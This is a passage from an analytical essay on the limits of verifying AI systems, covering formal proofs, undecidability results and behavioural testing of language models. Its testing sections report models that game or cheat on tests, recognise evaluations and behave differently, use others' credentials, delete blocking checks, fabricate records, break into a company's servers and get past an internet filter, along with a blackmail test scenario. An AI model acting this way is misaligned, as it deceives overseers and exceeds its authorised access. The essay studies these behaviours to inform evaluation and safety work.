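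For some of the most serious dangers, nobody has that knowledge. Hatfield-Dodds made this objection about DNA, and the state of biology supports him. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a living cell in unusual detail, but the cell had an artificially small set of genes and the simulation covered only 20 minutes of its life. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, nearly all far more complicated, and a harmful virus may take days or years to do its damage.

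A synthesis machine could still use a cruder safeguard and make only sequences on a list of those known to be harmless. Someone could state that rule precisely and verify a program that enforces it. But the machine would be useless for much new research, and the rule would depend on the list being right. Whenever people can't model harm, they face the same choice between a strict rule that also forbids many good uses and a looser one that doesn't guarantee safety.

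Another reply is that AI will soon write the world models, specifications and proofs. The verification of xv6 suggests that this is realistic for proofs, but less so for specifications, which the agents sometimes weakened. People would also have to check a world model written by AI, or at least test it against real-world data, which is scarce for rare disasters.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

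The largest public attempt to develop these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed the programme and first led it. Technical Area 1 covers the mathematical languages and software that people need to write models, specifications and proofs. Technical Area 2 was to develop AI systems that could use those tools, and in a call for applications ARIA planned its main phase for 2026 and 2027.

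ARIA stopped that phase in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said that ARIA would probably not have selected any team. He had come to expect ordinary commercial models to have many of the necessary abilities soon anyway, so a special team to develop them seemed much less valuable. ARIA now lists Technical Area 2 as cancelled and has expanded Technical Area 1 instead.

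Nora Ammann has since become programme director. In *Safeguarded AI*, she recalls that the 2024 plan was to demonstrate that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical fields. ARIA says early work in the next phase will probably focus on cybersecurity and microelectronics. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites proposals until 31 October 2026, promises answers by the end of November, and offers funding for a small number of projects.

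ARIA said it made the change because AI models had progressed, and it has not conceded that the critics were right about the physical world. But the new fields suit formal methods unusually well. A chip designer already has a precise model of the circuit, and a security engineer can often state exactly which data a program must not reveal, as the developers of seL4 did. Success in these fields would make computers safer, including the ones that run AI models, but it would be little evidence that anyone can write a world model for a virus or a crowded street.

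## Theorems that say verification is impossible

Some researchers argue that even if someone wrote a complete specification of harm, nobody could verify an AI system against it, because mathematicians have proved the task impossible. This is the strongest form of the view that AI systems are inherently hard to verify. How much such a theorem implies depends on which systems and which property it covers, how much time and memory it allows, and what kinds of verification it leaves possible.

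### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a checker existed. It could be used to write a program, D, that takes the code of any program and checks whether that program stops when given its own code as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if the checker's answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". When D is given its own code, whatever the checker answers about it is wrong, so no such checker can exist.

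In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost any question about what programs do. His theorem covers properties that depend only on a program's behaviour and not on how its code is written, such as never revealing a password. If some programs have the property and others don't, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Computer scientists call such a question *undecidable*.

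The proof shows that if we could always decide whether a program has the property, we could also decide whether a program stops. Suppose we want to know whether a program M stops on an input *w*. We assume that a program that runs forever without doing anything lacks the property, and we choose any program G that has it. We then build a new program N, which works in two steps.

- It runs M on *w* and throws away the result.
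- It does whatever G would do.

If M stops, N behaves exactly like G, so it has the property. If M never stops, N never reaches the second step, so it lacks the property. A method that could always decide whether N has the property could therefore always decide whether M stops, and Turing showed that no such method exists. If the program that does nothing has the property, as with most safety properties, the same argument works with a G that lacks it.

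*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this to a gatekeeper who has to approve programs written by an AI assistant. In one example, a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742.

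He also shows that confirming a violation can be easier than ruling one out. If a program opens the safe, a gatekeeper can confirm this by running the program until the safe opens, but no method of checking evidence can clear every program that never opens it. If the rule is instead that every customer must eventually get an answer, no method can confirm every violation either, because a late answer might still come.

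Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about all programs, but it doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to verify. Anyone can prove that a program that only prints "hello" never opens a safe, and someone may someday prove Goldbach's conjecture. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the command to open the safe. It assumes unlimited time and memory, and it doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know".

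Such a checker might rarely need that answer. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs and found that 1.6% opened the safe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions each, watching the first 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, watching 32 missed about 0.2%, and watching 128 missed none. He concludes that the hard cases are mostly programs designed to defeat the checker. But random programs are not much like real software, and he accepts that other programs would give different rates.

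### A network as a finite table

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single trained network with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its input. Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If there are 100,000 possible tokens and the input has 1,000 positions, the number of possible inputs is

100,000^1,000 = (10⁵)^1,000 = 10^5,000.

A network whose input has *L* bits has 2^*L* possible inputs. This number is finite, and the network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, so it always finishes. In principle, someone could list every input with its output and check each row. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, and they call the verification question decidable but intractable.

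"Intractable" understates the difficulty of checking every input. Even if each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had checked a trillion inputs a second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked only about 10¹¹⁰ by now. So the obstacle is now the amount of computation required, rather than a proof of impossibility. That amount depends on the method, and people don't have to check inputs one at a time. The proof about the heating and cooling network covered infinitely many temperatures with two cases. Exact verification of networks is NP-complete, but that too describes only the worst case.

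Pérez-Acle proves a similar result about how long checking takes for programs in general. Suppose every program has to finish within an hour. The gatekeeper can always find out whether a program opens the safe by running it for an hour in a sealed-off computer. Reading the code is not always quicker, because a program can contain a copy of his checking method, apply it to itself, and do the opposite of the verdict before the hour is up. A checker that is never wrong and never abstains must therefore sometimes take about as long as the program itself, though again, one that may abstain can be much faster.

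### Loops, files and tools

Undecidability comes back when developers run a network in a loop. Turing's imaginary computer consists of a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes symbols. A language model can replace the table, and a file can replace the tape. In each round, the model reads a little of the file, then outputs what to write and where to read next. If the file can grow without limit, the combination can in principle carry out any computation. An *agent*, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, can do so more directly if one of its tools runs code.

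Rice's theorem doesn't rule out verifying one ordinary program, but it does apply to an agent that will run any program a user sends it, because the agent's input can then be any program at all. No checker can decide, for every request, whether the agent will end up opening the safe.

However, a developer may not need to know that for each request. If the agent has no key to the safe and no way to get one, it will never open the safe, whatever anyone asks. The developer can prove this from the design of the lock without knowing anything about the network.

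Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking even an agent is a finite machine. But as Melo and colleagues point out, one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states. Limiting the number of steps also makes questions about the agent decidable, though answering them may still take a lot of computation.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Most recent impossibility results about AI are new applications of these old theorems. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper by Panigrahy and Sharan for the 2026 FORC conference on responsible computing, defines three properties of an AI system.

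- It is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
- It is *human-level* if it has at least some chance of solving every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. Suppose the system, A, judges whether programs always stop. Someone writes a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G stops, G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops immediately.

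If A answered "it stops", it would be wrong, so an accurate A never gives that answer. It follows that G does stop. People who trust A can work through this short argument and conclude that G stops, while A can never correctly tell them so. There is therefore a problem that they can solve and A can't. (This version assumes that A itself always finishes, but a longer construction avoids the assumption.)

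The result depends heavily on the definition of "trusted". The people's proof assumes that A is accurate, and the definition doesn't require them to have good grounds for assuming it. Without that assumption, they can prove only that *if* A is accurate, then G stops. The theorem doesn't rule out A proving that too. The people can go on to prove that G stops because they may use the premise that A is accurate, which A can't safely act on in this one case.

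The same construction applies to humans. Suppose a program shows its code to Alice, runs forever if she answers "it stops", and otherwise stops. If Alice never makes a false claim, she can't give that answer, but her colleague Bob can if he trusts her. By the definition above, Alice isn't capable of human-level reasoning. The theorem is correct, but it shows less about the difference between people and machines than its wording suggests.

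The theorem is also about using AI systems as verifiers rather than about verifying them. Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to other properties, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state, and to programs with a time limit. If a company uses an AI model to screen code and rejects every program for which the model answers "don't know", the theorem implies that the company will sometimes reject a harmless program.

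Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result concerns the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also consider fixing the failure by building a new system, A′, that gets G right, but someone can then write a new troublesome program for A′, and so on without end.

### Complexity and a corollary that doesn't follow

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that verification has a limit set by information rather than computing power. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(*x*) of a string of symbols *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because a short program can print them. A million random coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to contain nearly the whole list.

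In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin showed that any fixed system of mathematical proof can prove that a string's complexity exceeds a given number only if that number is below some limit. Suppose a system could prove that some string has a complexity above a million bits. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves such a statement, and print the string. The program needs perhaps 10,000 bits for the search and another 20 to write the number one million. A program of about 10,020 bits would therefore print a string that supposedly requires more than a million. So either the system proves falsehoods or it contains no such proof.

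Hasan applies this argument to single decisions by an AI system. He writes *x* for a record of the input, the output and the policy that the output should obey, and P(*x*) for the claim that it does obey. His theorem is that, for large enough *n*, no fixed and sound system can prove any statement of the form

P(*x*) and K(*x*) > *n*.

This is true, since such a proof would also prove that K(*x*) > *n*. From it he draws the corollary that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases whose complexity exceeds a given bound. The corollary doesn't follow, and he gives no separate proof of it.

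Suppose a policy limits a car's speed to 50 kilometres an hour. The input is a camera image with millions of unpredictable pixels, and the output is a speed of 40. The record of this input and output is extremely complex because of the image, but proving compliance only requires comparing 40 with 50. The same short check works for every compliant record, however complex. Nobody can prove that the image is complex, but a regulator doesn't need to know that to check compliance.

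Hasan also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, compliant records make up at least a fixed fraction of all strings of that length. The corollary still fails under this assumption, because a policy that accepts every string starting with 0 accepts half of all strings and can be checked by reading one symbol.

The conclusion is true for some policies. For example, if the output is a program that must never open the safe, every sound verifier will fail to approve some compliant programs. But this follows from the halting problem and doesn't depend on complexity.

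Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output, as other software already does. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with his corollary, because an AI system couldn't attach a proof in the complex cases if none existed.

### Building from proved parts

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI system, but they argue that this limit doesn't rule out verifying systems designed to have a desired property. They propose starting with a small set of components and operations proven to have that property, and building only what those operations allow. Every system built this way also has the property, so nobody has to examine each one afterwards, even though there are infinitely many.

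Their example is the property of always finishing. One layer of a network does a fixed number of multiplications and additions, so it finishes. If each of 50 layers finishes, the whole network does too. For an agent, they suggest a step counter that forces the agent into a final state when the count reaches a limit.

The approach can guarantee that a system finishes because combining two parts that always finish gives a whole that always finishes. Many safety properties don't carry over from the parts to the whole in this way. A component that looks up addresses and one that posts parcels may each be harmless alone, but together they can send something dangerous to a particular person's home. Melo and colleagues state that if a system always finishes, whether it is aligned with what people want becomes decidable, but it isn't necessarily aligned.

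Melo and colleagues also suggest adding a "judge" function that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless standard reply. The combined system then meets the judge's standard by construction, even if nobody understands the network. CompCert treats its unverified parts in much the same way. But nobody knows how to write a judge for harm in general, which Melo and colleagues name as the main practical difficulty and leave aside.

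Their figures show how small a system must be to check exhaustively. They propose limiting the number of cases to about 2⁸⁰, which would take a million computers, each checking a billion cases a second, about 38 years. That is the number of possible values of 80 bits, which is enough to store ten characters of ordinary English text.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that limiting AI systems to finite machines doesn't solve the problem. He concedes that one fixed, finite system is decidable. But he wants a guarantee that holds for all possible finite hardware, and a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can provide such guarantees in general. A regulator who has to approve one model on known hardware doesn't need a guarantee that broad.

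His second argument is about systems that rewrite themselves. He proves that, for some rules of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every system whether the next version will be safe if the present one is. He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

This goes too far. Suppose a program is "safe" if it answers every question, and suppose it rewrites itself according to its current answer to the first question. If that answer is even, the next version answers every question with that number plus two. If it is odd, the next version never answers. This rule satisfies the conditions of his theorem, since it would turn a safe program that always answers 1 into one that never answers. But a program that starts by answering 0 to everything will go on to answer 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet it can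 be proved with one line of arithmetic that it will always answer.

Developers could likewise require a proof for every new version before it replaces the old one. The theorem implies they would have to reject some safe improvements. How many useful improvements they would lose is an empirical question.

### Yampolskiy's general case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the broadest case that AI can't be verified. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) starts from the premise that a proof is only as trustworthy as the person or program that verified it. That verifier must be verified too, and so on, and the chain usually ends with a human whose reasoning nobody can verify. More checking therefore makes an error less likely but never rules it out.

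He adds that capability and control conflict, so a more intelligent system is harder to predict and verify. He quotes Gerwin Klein, of the seL4 project, as saying that nobody can verify the safety of a system whose behaviour is truly unexpected. But people can often set limits on behaviour they can't predict. For example, a chess program's moves may surprise its programmer, but she can still prove that it will never make an illegal one.

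Yampolskiy acknowledges that the endless chain of checkers affects mathematical proofs and ordinary software as well as AI. It therefore can't explain why AI would be harder to verify than a payroll program. The chain also matters less in practice than in principle because the checkers in proof assistants are small. He concedes that statistical methods should provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", which is also the most that boiler inspections have ever provided.

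Yampolskiy (2020) explains in a later paper, *On Controllability of AI*, why he doesn't think that is enough. He accepts that people can fully verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses, but he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself. He argues that partial safety doesn't count as safety when humanity's existence is at stake. Those stakes are a good reason to demand a very low probability of failure, but nothing meets a standard of certainty. In the terms of the multiplication example, this limit therefore lies in the demand.

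The usual reply to all these arguments is that software engineers have worked under the same theorems for decades. The operating system Linux lets users add small programs to its kernel, but its built-in eBPF verifier accepts only those it can prove safe. It rejects some harmless programs, which developers then rewrite. Ethereum, a network that runs programs for paying users, charges for each step of computation, so every program stops when the money runs out. Pérez-Acle gives both as examples of systems that work within the theorems' limits by giving something up. He points out that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, so it doesn't have to classify every program correctly.

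The reply is convincing about the theorems but doesn't show that AI will turn out like ordinary software. A programmer whose code eBPF rejects usually knows why the code is safe and can rewrite it so that the verifier can confirm this. Developers who train a network don't start with such a reason, and they can't simply rewrite the weights in a clearer form. This may well make networks much harder to verify, but the difficulty comes from how people produce them. Rice's theorem applies to hand-written and trained programs alike, so it can't explain the difference.

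### What the theorems imply about pace

Rice's theorem was 26 years old when De Millo and colleagues predicted that program verification would fail. Engineers have since verified a compiler and two operating-system kernels, even though the theorem still holds. Similarly, tools now check the collision-avoidance networks far faster, although the general problem is still NP-complete. Undecidability means that no single method will ever cover every program, so a better one will always be possible. It doesn't limit how quickly people find better methods or how many useful programs those methods cover.

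The results about how much computation verification requires imply that faster computers won't be enough. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible inputs by 100,000. Even if computers doubled in speed every year, it would take almost 17 years of hardware improvement to extend an exhaustive check by one token, and more than 16,000 years to reach 1,000 tokens. Fast progress has to come from regularities that let one proof cover many inputs, or from designs that make such proofs easier. The theorems don't settle whether large trained networks contain enough of these regularities.

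The theorems may matter more as AI systems improve, because the hard cases in the proofs are programs designed to defeat their checker. Programmers rarely write such programs by accident, but an attacker with a copy of the checker might write one on purpose, and so might a capable AI model with something to hide. Rejecting every program that can't be verified would still be safe, but it might mean rejecting a growing number of useful programs.

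## Testing large language models

Developers of large language models can't prove that a model is safe, so they decide whether to release it mostly by giving it tasks and judging what it does. This practice, *behavioural evaluation*, needs a set of tasks, a program that passes each task to the model and carries out any commands the model issues, and a way to grade the result. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 bug reports from open-source projects. The model gets a report and the code as it stood at the time, then edits the code. A grading program runs the tests that came with the project's own fix, and the model scores a point if they pass.

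Other evaluations look for misconduct. Anthropic's 2025 report on its model Claude Opus 4 describes a test set in a fictional company, where the model can read staff email. The emails show that the company is about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. The testers watch whether the model blackmails the engineer. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures in other models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these agents have found models that used someone else's credentials to finish a task, deleted checks that blocked them, or made up records without telling the user.

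### Showing that something is absent

If a model breaks into a test server, and really did the task, that one success is enough to show that it can break into servers of that kind. It is much harder to support an *absence claim*, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A hidden objective is a goal that a model acquired in training without its developers intending it, and that it doesn't reveal.

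Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no amount of testing can show that a model has no hidden objective. Tests record only what a model does, and a model that conceals an objective throughout the tests leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

They also argue that governments now rely on such claims. They list 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and compare the model access each one depends on with the access outside evaluators can usually get. Sixteen got an amber rating, meaning that evaluators could at least partly close the gap if developers gave them more access under controlled conditions. Three got a red rating because they depend on access that evaluators don't have at any scale. These are the European AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, California's SB-53 of 2025, and an earlier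 California bill that the governor vetoed. Only Singapore's testing framework was partly green, since it mostly covers things that people can measure from outside. A United Nations resolution got no rating.

The inventory is less convincing than the argument. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal texts. They write that SB-53 has no civil penalties, but it allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law requires developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and Seth and Sankarapu infer from this that a meaningful assessment has to show the absence of hidden objectives. They acknowledge that many regulators may deliberately ask for a well-documented process instead of proof of a result. If so, the law requires less than they suggest, although tests still can't show that a hidden objective is absent.

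### Whether the argument needs models that recognise tests

Seth and Sankarapu assume that a model with a hidden objective would conceal it in every test. Suppose instead that each test has a chance *q* of revealing the objective. If *q* is 1%, the chance that 500 tests all fail to reveal it is about 0.7%, by the same arithmetic as for failures in other software. After 500 such tests, an evaluator who initially thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden objective should lower her estimate to less than 0.1%. If *q* is zero, her estimate stays at 10% however many tests she runs. Their argument therefore works only if *q* is zero or extremely small.

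This can happen through *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It can also happen without that recognition, for example if a model sabotages code only when working for one particular company and the testers never mention that company. An ordinary program can also contain a hidden trigger of this kind, although someone who inspects the code may find it.

If a model can't tell tests from real use, and the tests are a fair sample of real use, it will misbehave equally often in both. A long run of tests without failures is then evidence that the hidden objective rarely affects what the model does, though not that the objective is absent. For most purposes that would be enough, since a goal can do harm only by influencing behaviour. It wouldn't be enough if a single act could cause a disaster, because nobody can run enough tests to show that such an act is sufficiently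 unlikely.

Testing is still useful when a model recognises tests imperfectly, but it takes more tests. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it classifies a situation as real, and it classifies 80% of real conversations and 10% of tests that way. Misbehaviour is then eight times as common in real use as in tests. To show that it happens in fewer than one real conversation in a thousand, an evaluator needs about 24,000 tests without misbehaviour, which is feasible, instead of the 3,000 that would be enough if the model couldn't tell tests from real use. If the model mistakes only one test in 10,000 for real use, the evaluator needs 24 million. Whether the difficulty is practical or close to absolute depends on how well models can recognise tests, which researchers have begun to measure.

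### Measurements of evaluation awareness

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of training against covert misconduct such as lying and sabotage. Across 26 tests, the training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and in one experimental training run the share of cases in which they did so rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) recounts that misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed this awareness. The fall to 0.4% therefore probably overstates how much the training would improve behaviour in real use.

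A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models directly in *EvalDetectBench*. They used 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the request seemed to come from someone with a genuine need. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record from real use 89% of the time. The weakest models did so 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families they examined.

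These figures show what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted. They also depend on the conversations being judged. Every model rated real conversations with Claude as more realistic than real conversations with GPT or Gemini models. Which model had produced a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in the scores.

Models' awareness that they are being tested may depend partly on how developers train them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, attributes this awareness mainly to the training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and less to the model's size. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

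Knowing that they are being tested may make models behave worse. Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases, but in only 5% to 24% of the real ones. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect the warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, presumably because they treated the warnings as a trick. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, but the result suggests that a bad score can be as misleading as a good one.

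An informal experiment from November 2026 comes closer to the pattern that worries Seth and Sankarapu. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong author peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also very rarely took the shortcut in most of peralice's other traps, but it exploited a flaw in an ordinary coding benchmark. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added sentence may also have worked as a hint to behave well.

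Anthropic's researchers look in a model's internal computations for awareness that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of their audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. It objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, so readers can't correct the test results for its effect.

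Outside testers have sometimes been unable to reach a conclusion. Apollo received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model in February. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo said it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), partly because of the model's strong awareness of tests.

Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. OpenAI describes building tests from incidents in the real use of a model that works on long tasks. When the model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in use, so the tests tracked its real behaviour. But OpenAI also warns, according to Infobae's summary, that a setting that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even replays of real conversations can fail if the simulated replies from the model's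 tools are inconsistent.

It is too early to call this an intrinsic limit. No one has proved that a test must differ noticeably from real use, and some of the differences that models detect are mistakes in the tests. Developers can also monitor real use, which is representative by definition, but this finds failures only after they happen. The trend is still unfavourable. A model can recognise a test from one wrong detail, so a tester has to reproduce every relevant detail of real use.

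### Faulty tests and tests that models outgrow

Evaluations can also fail for reasons unrelated to hidden objectives. Human developers screened SWE-bench Verified for faulty problems before its release in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from the set, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 alone make up about 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would push their scores up.

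The research organisation Epoch AI had similar trouble with FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026 it published a correction addressing errors in 42% of the problems. Three months later, the Chinese news site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest part of the corrected set. Epoch declared that part *saturated*, meaning that the best models score too highly on it to be told apart.

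These limits come from the testing methods, because better checking removes the errors without changing the models. The errors still matter to anyone who relied on the scores before the test was fixed, and the fixed test may not stay useful for long.

Cheating makes the same difficulty worse. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model should complete half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. The estimate of its horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts the attempts in which it cheated.

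| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Cheating explains only part of the uncertainty, because METR also has few tasks that are long enough. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

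METR could write more long tasks, but the work grows with the models' abilities. Suppose it wants twenty tasks of 160 hours each and pays an expert to do each one to measure how long it takes. That is 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of work for one person. If the models' horizon doubles every six months, an equivalent set of tasks will require four times as much work a year later. Testers could therefore remain behind the models even though each individual test is possible to build.

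METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This illustrates the problem with absence claims, since a clean record could mean either that a model behaves well or that it hides its misconduct. METR also points out that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

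Even a valid test score can verify a model only if someone has said in advance which score would be unacceptable. The blogger thezvi complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic reports rising results on biological risks without making clear what result would have crossed its next threshold.

### A new leader every seven weeks

Epoch AI counts 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader kept its place for about seven weeks. A three-month evaluation of a new leader would usually end after that model had lost the lead.

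This count exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it includes models from every company and people keep using a model after a better one appears. A hospital can keep the version it has tested for years, as long as the developer continues to offer it. But developers withdraw old models. When METR (2026) introduced its current tasks in January, it retested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available to the public.

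Results can also go out of date while the model stays the same. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that developers change the software around a model and users change how they use it, so an accurate audit may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. They also describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two unachievable at present. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

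Neural networks don't inherently require rapid replacement. A network with frozen weights stays the same for as long as its owner keeps the file, unlike a boiler or an aircraft. But the technology makes replacement easy. An airline has to buy new aircraft, while a developer can move millions of users to a new model overnight. AI developers would have to hold back deliberately to keep their designs stable, which airliner manufacturers do partly because change is so expensive.

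### The pauses of 2026

Some AI developers temporarily paused training or testing in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of Astra's training for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards. thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying, "I think it is a good time to slow down." Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

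OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in a training run got past a filter that restricted its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, the pause covered all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the company's statement that this model shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

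The pauses show that developers can slow down, even in the middle of a training run. They are weaker evidence that developers could wait for verification to catch up, because the August pauses lasted weeks and the companies used them mainly to add monitoring and other safeguards. Each company also has to consider that its rivals may continue. The pace is therefore largely a collective choice that no single developer can settle.

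In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before training continues on frontier models, the most capable ones. Under such a rule, training of the next model would have to wait until someone could make a convincing case for it.

The rule wouldn't make absence claims easier to prove, but a safety case doesn't have to include one. It can rest on the argument that a model would do little damage even if it had a hidden objective, because its access is restricted and its actions are monitored. Seth and Sankarapu accept such arguments, but note that they hold only as long as the restrictions do. They also leave open whether the model has the objective, which Seth and Sankarapu think matters under some laws.

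### Safety as a property of the whole system

Some researchers think all this testing examines the wrong thing. In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that in most cases nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people use it. Their example is a phishing email, which might tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask her to click a link. The email is ordinary. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which isn't shown to the model, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails.

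They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in the filters that scan incoming email. They would still have testers attack models, but to learn what criminals will soon be able to do, since someone can always misuse a model. They say the argument applies mainly to misuse and less strongly to accidents. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context.

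*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to accidents. (AUC, the area under a curve, is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) The paper draws on the study of disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where safety depended on how machines, people and organisations interacted. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, so a good benchmark score, though necessary, doesn't establish that a system is safe.

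American health providers used a program to select patients for extra care. It estimated how ill patients were from how much their care had cost. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. It could still have done extremely well on a test of how accurately it predicted costs, because the mistake was using cost as a measure of illness.

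Kroll and colleagues deny that AI is an entirely new kind of technology that needs its own concept of safety. They argue that AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment" and that developers neglect methods other dangerous industries already use. If they are right, much of the difficulty comes from assessing the model apart from any particular use. A bank that uses a model to sort letters can say what would count as a failure and who would notice it, but the model's developer can't do this for every use.

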